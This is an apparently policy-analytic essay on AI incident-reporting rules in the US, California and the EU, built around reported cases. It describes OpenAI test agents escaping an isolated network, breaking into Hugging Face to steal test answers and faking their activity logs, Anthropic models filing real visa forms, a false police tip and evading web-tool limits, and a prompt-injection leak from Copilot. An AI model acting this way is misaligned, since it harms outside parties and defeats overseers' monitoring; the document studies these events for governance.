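Five days after Trump named its leaders, the Force issued a statement responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had misused outside systems, including by filing visa applications on a government website. The Force said SI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, called this a national security obligation, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the statement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

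The statement creates no legal duty, so prosecutors couldn't charge a developer with disobeying the Force for failing to report that its agent had entered a stranger's network. It cites no statute, doesn't define an incident and sets no deadline more precise than "immediately". Curi and colleagues point out that it leaves penalties and enforcement unclear. De Mooy explains that even an executive order can't create new mandatory rules or penalties unless it uses powers that Congress has already granted, and a statement to a news outlet carries less legal weight than an executive order.

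The Force based its claim partly on the September accord, which it called a memorandum of understanding. But officials can do little to enforce a promise that carries no penalties, and companies that never signed it aren't bound by it.

A developer might still be unwise to ignore the statement, because the officials who lead the Force have powers in their other jobs. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so Ferguson might pursue a signatory that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. The Pentagon is a large customer. The administration had also shown in June, with the order against Anthropic's Fable 5, that it could use export controls to take a model off the market.

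The president could probably create a binding duty to report without Congress. The 2023 executive order based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, and De Mooy mentions the same law as a way to compel companies now. The Force didn't invoke it, so the binding duties to report remained those in state and European law. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met the state definition.

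### Control incidents and near misses

The October guidance is more useful than the statement in one respect, because it defines what a developer should look for. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and thereby undermines the rules or safeguards that its operator put in place to keep it within its task or under human oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

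Under the guidance, an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. Suppose a developer asks an agent to look for flaws in a practice network, and the agent gets onto the company's real payroll server, changes nothing and leaves within a minute. That is a control incident under the guidance, but it would not count as an incident in California, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive anyone. If the agent had found a working password for the payroll server but its session had ended before it got in, the developer could record a near miss.

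The definition also extends beyond computer security to agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. In the Rotterdam example, the agent had silenced alarms at two other warehouses without causing a leak. Under the European Code these were near misses, but under the guidance they would probably be control incidents because the agent had already overridden a control.

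The guidance leaves out events where an attacker was the main cause. If a stranger hides instructions in an email and an AI assistant follows them, the agencies treat the assistant as having been instructed, so they wouldn't class the event as a control incident. That makes sense for studying how agents behave by themselves, but a government that counted only control incidents would learn little about how easily criminals can take over an agent.

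The agencies don't always describe control incidents the same way. In its press release announcing the guidance, NSA (2026) describes them as involving actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance also counts actions that never leave the company. A safety team that read only the press release might decide that the payroll incident wasn't worth reporting.

The last three of the guidance's ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the document creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but the document calls them voluntary and carries no penalty. A developer that follows the guidance faithfully would tell the government far more than the state laws require, though no law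 requires developers to follow it.

### Pressure without published rules

De Mooy accepts that a government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to how the administration has done it. In the two months after the June order, the review process had no published criteria or defined timelines, and its legal basis was mostly pressure on companies that expected to be worse off if they resisted than if they complied. In that time officials also kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days and GPT-5.6 on restricted release for two weeks. Around 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials chose those organisations. The White House then said it would keep the framework for future reviews secret.

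Under such a system, officials can treat similar companies differently and nobody can prove it. If two developers each report that an agent got into a customer's files, one might get a private phone call while the other gets a public rebuke and a delayed release. Officials may have a good reason, or the second company may have annoyed someone in the White House. Without a published standard, neither the company nor Congress can tell. The problem is worse when the same people cooperate with companies and investigate them. Ferguson, for example, was present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, and had opened an FTC investigation into both over agents that escaped their test environments.

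Supporters of the voluntary approach can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Models differ in ways that officials may know about only from classified information, so unequal treatment isn't always unfair. Capabilities also change quickly, so a threshold published in June may be useless by December. If developers know exactly what triggers a review, they can design a model to fall just below the threshold. BGR thinks some people may dispute the length of the review but calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

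The government can publish its rules while keeping its test methods secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked for decades with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Without a new law, officials could publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, give written reasons for restricting a model, let the developer appeal to another authority, and report each year how many models they reviewed and for how long.

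The critics' complaint is also relevant to the choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting. A voluntary system collects only what developers want to share, unless officials press them for more. That pressure creates something close to a legal duty, without the definitions, deadlines and right to go to court that normally come with one. The Force's October statement has this problem.

### What the Force had produced by December

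The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They assigned Michael to build a reporting system that would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. That is a wider range of events than the agencies' guidance covers.

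On 12 November the AI task force discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

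The Force had trouble even deciding which agencies to include in the discussion. In early November, Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the Force's work, although it is one of the three agencies behind the October guidance. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the Force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. In a letter to Clayton that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, senators urged the Force to bring together developers, infrastructure operators, NIST and CISA to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks.

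By early December, the Force had a charter, a commissioned report and a request to other agencies about liability. No finished version of Michael's reporting system had appeared publicly. He may have had a private version in use, since the White House had already decided to keep its review framework secret. But a developer outside the accord would have had no published form, definition or deadline from the Force to follow. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

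## Whether reports reveal the events that matter

A reporting rule is useful only if it covers the events a government needs to know about. The best test so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's reporting law had been in force for six months, and officials there concluded that it didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in to them.

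### The breach and how it came out

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated network with no direct connection to the internet. For the test, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them, and also entered four accounts on other online services. OpenAI thinks they were fixated on passing the test and had no wider aim. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that the company says it never meant to release.

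Hugging Face found out about the attack before OpenAI did. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By Covino and colleagues' account, OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. It took public responsibility on 21 July.

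Later accounts placed the start of the incident earlier. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert from 27 June. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff let the test continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

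OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 agents found the message board, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

### The state definition, element by element

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. They wrote in July, before most of these details were public. Because the breach injured nobody, only the definition's deception category could apply, and that category has three elements.

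One requirement is that the model deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks a lot like deception, though they may simply have used every means they could find. Arnold and Llerena noted that nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which became public in August, make the case for deception much stronger.

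The behaviour must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. The statute excludes deception in a test of deception, but OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack targets in a controlled environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement arguably met, which seems the better reading.

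Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to satisfy. The breach cost little money and came nowhere near causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nearly every improvement in a model makes it more capable of harm, so this element would exclude almost nothing if greater capability were enough to satisfy it. But the statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and this breach was one. Agents that can break into a technology company unaided may also be able to break into a hospital.

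An event is reportable only if it meets all three elements. If a company's lawyer gives each element a 70 percent chance of being met and treats them as independent, the chance that the event is reportable is about 34 percent.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow testified 16 days before the public learned about the faked logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee holding the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

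California then sought the information in other ways. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes a demand for records, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, blaming the breach on a lack of safeguards. The state therefore sued over an event that had been too minor for a short confidential notice. OpenAI itself seems to think the law is too weak. It had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen it.

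### A trigger that needs the answer first

Officials want a report so that they can find out whether a model deceived its developer, how it did so, and how dangerous that makes it. But under the state definition, the developer doesn't have to report until it has answered those questions itself. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so it makes no sense for the law to require it in advance.

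A developer that investigates less has less to report, as the faked logs show. In July a lawyer could honestly have written that there was no clear evidence of deception. Outside specialists took several weeks to find such evidence, and they had access only because OpenAI had let them in. If the company had simply told its engineers to fix the network, the evidence might never have surfaced.

A trigger that depends on harm has a similar defect, because it can delay the report until after the harm is done. Suppose an AI agent gets into a water company's control system and leaves a hidden way to return. If a criminal finds it eight months later and uses it to poison somebody, the developer may then have to file a report, but the water company, the police and the newspapers will already know about the poisoning.

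It also matters when a developer counts as having discovered an incident. If the alert on 27 June had counted as discovery, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Counting from 18 July, the deadline would have been 2 August, and OpenAI voluntarily published its statement 12 days before that. On that reading, the incident supports the case for voluntary reporting.

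A better trigger would depend on something an engineer can readily observe, such as an agent reaching a computer that its operator never authorised it to use. The engineer can confirm that from a network log in an hour, without having to work out what the agent intended. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident in roughly this way. That definition would very likely have covered the breach, but developers do not have to follow the guidance.

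Arnold and Llerena would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. This could be something unexpected, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be sufficient to require a report but no longer necessary.

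This is a clear improvement, but a company whose agents have already escaped five times could say that a sixth escape was not "unexpected". Arnold and Llerena also want an authority to have the power to revise the list of events, and it could fix this problem by explicitly adding escapes to the list.

### What Europe was told

OpenAI did notify the European authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made the Hugging Face breach reportable but may not cover future ones. One reason is that the duty to report begins when a developer places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the model chiefly responsible for the breach was never released. But OpenAI described only that model as pre-release, so the Commission could argue that the other model involved,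 GPT-5.6 Sol, brought the breach within the Act.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree on how this applies to a model that starts in a contained test and ends up in someone else's computers. A company could argue that it was only doing research, while Hugging Face could argue that its servers count as real-world conditions.

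Two other incidents at OpenAI suggest that reporting depends heavily on how the Act is interpreted. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about one, in which agents took over a German wiki in May. The Commission said the AI Office knew about the other, which officials call "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

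European officials could at least demand more information after an inadequate first report, which reduces the harm such a report can do. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that officials were investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring.

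A reporting trigger doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki takeover, which no monitoring system had caught. In late July, Anthropic said that systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the hacks had gone undetected at the time. KQED warned that same month that the silence of other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, didn't mean they had had no incidents. By September, Meta had disclosed one too.

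### GovAI's remedies

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes the most complete set of fixes. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers themselves, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. None of the incidents became public through mandatory reporting systems, although several places had them. The brief makes seven recommendations, which would have affected the Hugging Face case roughly as follows.

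| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The alert of 27 June might have led to a report before the attack |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nobody would need to ask whether the model was on the market |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Outside investigators wouldn't have needed OpenAI's invitation |
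| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were before it called the police |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Investigators could have gone back to the irregular activity in May |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting a mere suspicion |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test networks for the same weaknesses |

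Near misses are the most valuable addition because reporting them gives officials a chance to act before harm occurs. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June, would set a seven-day deadline, so a report on the June alert would have reached officials by 4 July, a week before the attack. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise the alert as a near miss, and they reviewed it and let the test continue. An official reading two paragraphs about an odd message board might also have taken no action, but one who had already received similar reports from two other developers would have had good reason to call the company.

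The second recommendation would change which models the rules cover. Until recently, proposals for incident reporting mostly concerned models customers were already using. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for instance, called for a legal mandate on national security grounds but still described a "post-deployment" regime. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. If so, the most informative incidents will tend to happen inside companies, where a rule tied to public release doesn't apply. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use but don't have to mention a particular escape.

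A duty to keep records would make mistakes about the reporting trigger easier to correct, because officials who decide in August that an event in June mattered could still examine it. The breach shows that a good rule would have to specify the period and subjects the records must cover. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security failures, or how well the company had responded. Since agents had tampered with their logs, a developer would also need to store copies where its agents can't change them.

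Arnold and Llerena list what such records should cover: how hard it was to get out of the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether anything similar had happened before, and how long it took to detect the breach and then to stop it. SB 53 doesn't require a report to include any of this information.

### The cost of a wider trigger

A wider trigger produces more reports, and most of them will concern nothing serious. Nobody has a good estimate of how many there would be. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. An online summary of the paper gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. But it also cites hospital studies in which 82 percent of safety events injured nobody,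 18 percent caused minor injuries and fewer than 1 percent caused serious ones, which is only four or five harmless events for each harmful one. An AI regulator that now receives ten reports of harm a year could therefore expect anywhere from about 45 to 3,000 near misses.

Suppose, hypothetically, that frontier developers' monitoring tools raise 10,000 alerts a year about agents, and 10 of those alerts are early signs of something dangerous. If a reporting rule covers 9 of those 10 and 5 percent of the harmless alerts, the government receives about 509 reports, and more than 98 percent of them are false alarms.

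If an official spends two hours on each report, 509 reports take about 1,000 hours, or half of one person's year. If each report takes 40 hours of checking logs and interviewing engineers, the total is over 20,000 hours, and the agency needs at least ten people. A wide trigger is therefore workable as long as most reports get a quick reading and the agency chooses well which few to pursue. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

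The burden on companies also depends on the length of each report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a broad trigger for very short notices and a narrow one for detailed disclosures. While engineers are still trying to contain an incident, a brief notice would be enough, with the full account to follow. Developers could gather less urgent events into periodic reports, perhaps with identifying details removed. Arnold and Llerena also warn about duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company can most easily avoid reporting by doing a cursory one.

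There is still a real danger that officials become used to harmless reports. OpenAI's own staff saw a warning on 27 June and judged it unimportant, even though they had full access to the network and everyone who ran it. An official who has read 400 similar notices that year is unlikely to do better unless the notice includes a striking fact, for example that the agents had been passing messages to one another.

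### What a collection of incidents can show

A single incident can reveal a weakness that nobody had considered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft 365 Copilot, from which researchers extracted sensitive information by hiding instructions in an email to the user. Any company whose assistant reads email could learn from that case. A large collection of incidents can also show patterns, such as which safeguards fail most often. Aviation and healthcare use detailed records of accidents and near misses for both purposes.

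The public collections for AI are much thinner. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit cases and editors to check them. Its 2,000 or more reports are usually news articles, and they cover fewer incidents because several can describe the same event. Wei and Heim value this database and two similar collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, as a first step, but find that all three often lack the information needed to learn how to prevent a recurrence. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and such outsiders rarely have a company's logs.

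The companies may have relevant records that they don't call incident records. The AI Incident Database's blog describes "incident analogues" such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without creating a record of "harm" that could be used in a lawsuit.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, relies on software instead of volunteers. Since 2023, its AI Incident Monitor has searched the web for news stories and classified them. The results include a lot of noise. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (OECD, 2026), has an AI-generated summary of an interruption that Anthropic fixed within an hour. Another, *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (OECD, 2026), concerns three developers working together to stop rivals from copying their models. Both entries carry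 a warning that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The monitor's count could rise because AI has become more dangerous or only because newspapers are covering it more.

In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing an incident so that countries can compare their records. The European Commission wants incident monitoring under the AI Act to follow it wherever possible, according to the draft guidance on high-risk systems. Shared categories would help officials in different countries recognize that they were dealing with the same fault, but would not uncover incidents that nobody had recorded.

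California's first yearly summary could truthfully show no incidents for 2026, although agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems around that time. Officials could build a better summary from confidential reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that on 16 November the European AI Office gave its advisory forum an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

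### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim sort the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. The table adds how California's SB 53 fits each one.

| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable for harm | Mostly learning, with fines for large developers that don't report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may |
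| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mostly safety; security if access to the weights leads to injury or death |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events, plus some deception that hurts nobody |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
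| Action after a report | Sharing information, publishing it, auditing, or regulating | Sharing within government, and a yearly summary without names |

The fourth dimension is how far the risk has developed. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and a situation is a hazard exposed to the outside world. In the Hugging Face case, the flaw in OpenAI's isolated network was the hazard. It became a situation once the company ran agents there that could exploit it. The activity behind the June alert was a near miss, at least if nobody outside had yet been harmed, and the break-in was a harm event. A government could require a report at any of these points. The earlier the point it chooses, the more reports it will get and the smaller the share that will turn out to matter.

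The choices also affect one another. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the penalties that hold a company accountable also discourage candid reports. A government that wants both may have to run two systems.

The second dimension, who reports, probably deserves more attention than lawmakers have given it. If SB 53 had covered near misses but relied only on developers to report them, California still would not have heard about the German wiki, because OpenAI didn't know about it. Other industries gather reports from many sources. In the United States, for example, one central system supplies most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff provide 7 percent of the reports in the federal database and add detail to another 7 percent. One study estimated that 91 percent of these collisions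 are reported.

### More reports with no more danger

Nobody knows the equivalent of that 91 percent for AI, and without it the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. The following figures are invented.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Year 3 | 200 | 30% | 60 |

Changes in the number of reports may not match changes in the number of AI incidents. In a hypothetical example, 100 incidents occur in each of the first two years, but companies report three times as many of them in the second year, perhaps because the law has become clearer. A headline would probably say that incidents had tripled. In the third year, incidents double but the number of reports stays the same. A legislature that watched only the reports would be alarmed in the second year instead of the third.

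Even an accurate count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were in use. If incidents doubled between the first and third years while the number of agents companies ran quadrupled, incidents per agent would have halved, but the public would still face twice as many incidents. The rate per agent is more useful for judging how reliable the agents are, and the total for judging how much harm they do. Officials can calculate the rate only if developers also report how much they use their agents.

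Officials can estimate what share of incidents developers report by comparing the reports with a second, independent source, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in the first year, while researchers, victims and journalists independently find 25, of which developers had reported 5. This suggests that developers report about a fifth of all incidents, which puts the estimated total at about 100. Suppose that in the second year developers report 60 incidents, including 15 of the 25 that outsiders find. The estimated share reported rises to 60 percent, and the estimated total is still about 100. Officials could tell that reporting had improved and that the number of incidents hadn't grown.

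The method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently, which is doubtful for AI. A spectacular break-in is more likely than a quiet one to reach both the newspapers and the regulator. If this raised the first year's overlap from 5 to 10, officials would estimate a total of 50 incidents when there were actually 100. Outsiders also have almost no chance of finding an incident that never leaves a company's network, so the estimate largely leaves out incidents from internal use.

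Officials would have to ask the companies directly about those incidents. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every frontier developer how many times in the past year an internal model or agent went beyond what it was authorised to do, and how many of those events the company disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public. Congress could use the answers to calculate each developer's reporting rate, but only for events the developer had noticed.

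## Whether developers will report candidly

A developer that files an incident report bears most of the burden, while others get most of the benefit. If one of its agents has copied files from a customer's network, a full report lets officials warn other customers and lets rival developers look for the same fault in their own agents. The developer may be sued, get bad press, lose customers to those rivals, and have to delay its next release while its engineers answer questions.

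Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million (the numbers are invented). If the company keeps quiet, there is a 20 percent chance that someone finds out anyway, and it then loses the same $10 million plus an extra amount for having hidden the incident. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if that extra amount is above $40 million. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the threshold falls to $10 million.

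Many people at frontier developers care about safety, and a company that wants a reputation for caution can gain from reporting frankly what went wrong. But these motives for candor are probably weakest in the companies with the most to hide.

### A reason not to look

A company can also avoid having to report bad news by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. A firm must publish whatever it learns if disclosure is mandatory, but can publish good results and withhold bad ones if disclosure is voluntary.

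When a firm doesn't publish test results, customers can't tell whether it found something bad or never tested, so they become only somewhat suspicious. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can therefore gain a lot from a good result and lose little from a bad one, which it can withhold. A duty to disclose removes that protection, so firms test less.

Suppose a developer earns 100 if customers know that its model is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous, and 55 if they know that nobody has tested it. A test is equally likely to find the model safe or dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests earns 60 on average, so it will pay at most 5 for the test. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that reports nothing earns less than 55, say 45, because some customers suspect it is hiding a bad result. A developer that tests then earns 100 if the result is good and 45 if it withholds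 a bad one, or 72.5 on average, so the test is worth up to 27.5. The developer will therefore run a test that costs 15 only if disclosure is voluntary.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their model, voluntary disclosure is better when the extra good news that reaches customers outweighs the bad news that firms hide. This part of the argument applies poorly to frontier AI, because a government worried about catastrophes needs the bad news most. But mandatory disclosure may still discourage testing, which is a serious concern because testing lets developers find and fix faults even if they tell no one about them. The basic model leaves out this benefit.

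In the model, the problem disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and mandatory disclosure makes no difference. This result is little help with an AI catastrophe, which could cause damage exceeding the developer's assets and could injure people who were never its customers.

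A better remedy is to require the testing as well. If a government could perfectly control how much firms find out, Polinsky and Shavell write, it should make them disclose all of it. Real testing rules are much less complete. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they need not test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

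A minimum requirement for frontier developers might be to search the records of every test in which an agent could reach the internet. In 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. SecurityWeek reports that this scan missed a separate batch, which the company came across in August while compiling material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. A rule that required only "a scan" would have let the company stop after the first one, and it found the fourth case because it had agreed to share its records with METR.

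### Pilots, device makers and hacked companies

The best-known system for candid reporting began after a plane crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

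The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names from the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The system has received about two million reports, and gets around 100,000 in a typical recent year.

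Frontier AI differs from aviation in ways that affect how candidly developers will report. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so removing a name from a report hides who made the mistake. But if a summary says that a coding agent escaped from a test network in July, and only five companies could have been running such an agent, their rivals will probably guess which one it was. Pilots also report as individuals, with a strong personal interest in the next flight being safe and no trade secrets to protect.

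A reporting system modelled more closely on the FAA's would take reports from engineers as well as companies. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for particular groups of workers, including dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants. An AI version might have one channel for the staff who run tests and another for the contractors who build test environments. Both groups could report to a body such as CAISI, which tests models but doesn't punish developers.

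Medical devices offer a less encouraging comparison. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals had no duty to report these problems until Congress imposed one in 1990.

Medical device manufacturers must generally tell the FDA within 30 days about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between 2019 and 2022. About 71 percent arrived on time. Around 14 percent were late, most of them by at least five months, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. The study couldn't count events that manufacturers never reported.

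Like a frontier developer, a medical device maker has to report on its own product, while patients may be preparing to sue. A patient or doctor usually sees the harm a device causes, whereas an unreleased model's behavior may be visible only to its developer. Late reports should be much easier to catch among frontier developers, though. The study covered about 3,000 manufacturers, while a regulator overseeing only five developers could phone each one every week.

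Cyberattacks are probably the closest comparison, because the evidence is often in a company's own logs and the company can choose not to disclose it. In 2022 the FBI secretly entered the network of Hive, a ransomware gang. Agents could see who the victims were, and only about 20 percent had reported the attack to law enforcement. Few studies of reporting have such a good count of unreported cases, though many of the victims probably had no legal duty to tell the FBI.

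Investors' reactions help explain why companies stay silent about cyberattacks. A 2018 study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of a disclosure and about 3.6 percent in the month of an exposure. At face value, a company that cared only about its share price would keep quiet if it thought the chance of exposure was below about 19 percent (0.7 divided by 3.6). The true threshold is likely to be higher, because companies seemed to disclose the milder attacks and hide the severe ones, and disclosing a severe attack would probably lower a company's share price by more than 0.7 percent.

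A developer whose agent hacks another company has more to lose from disclosing the incident than a company that was hacked, because the developer is the source of the harm. But the developer can't count on secrecy if the target notices the attack. Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility.

### What Anthropic disclosed in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action its models took without permission: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Two cases of form-filling got most of the attention.

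In one case, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer explains that when the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and told Curi and colleagues that nobody had hacked its systems.

In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone nearby who matched the description, and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging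 in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not address forms in general. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports.

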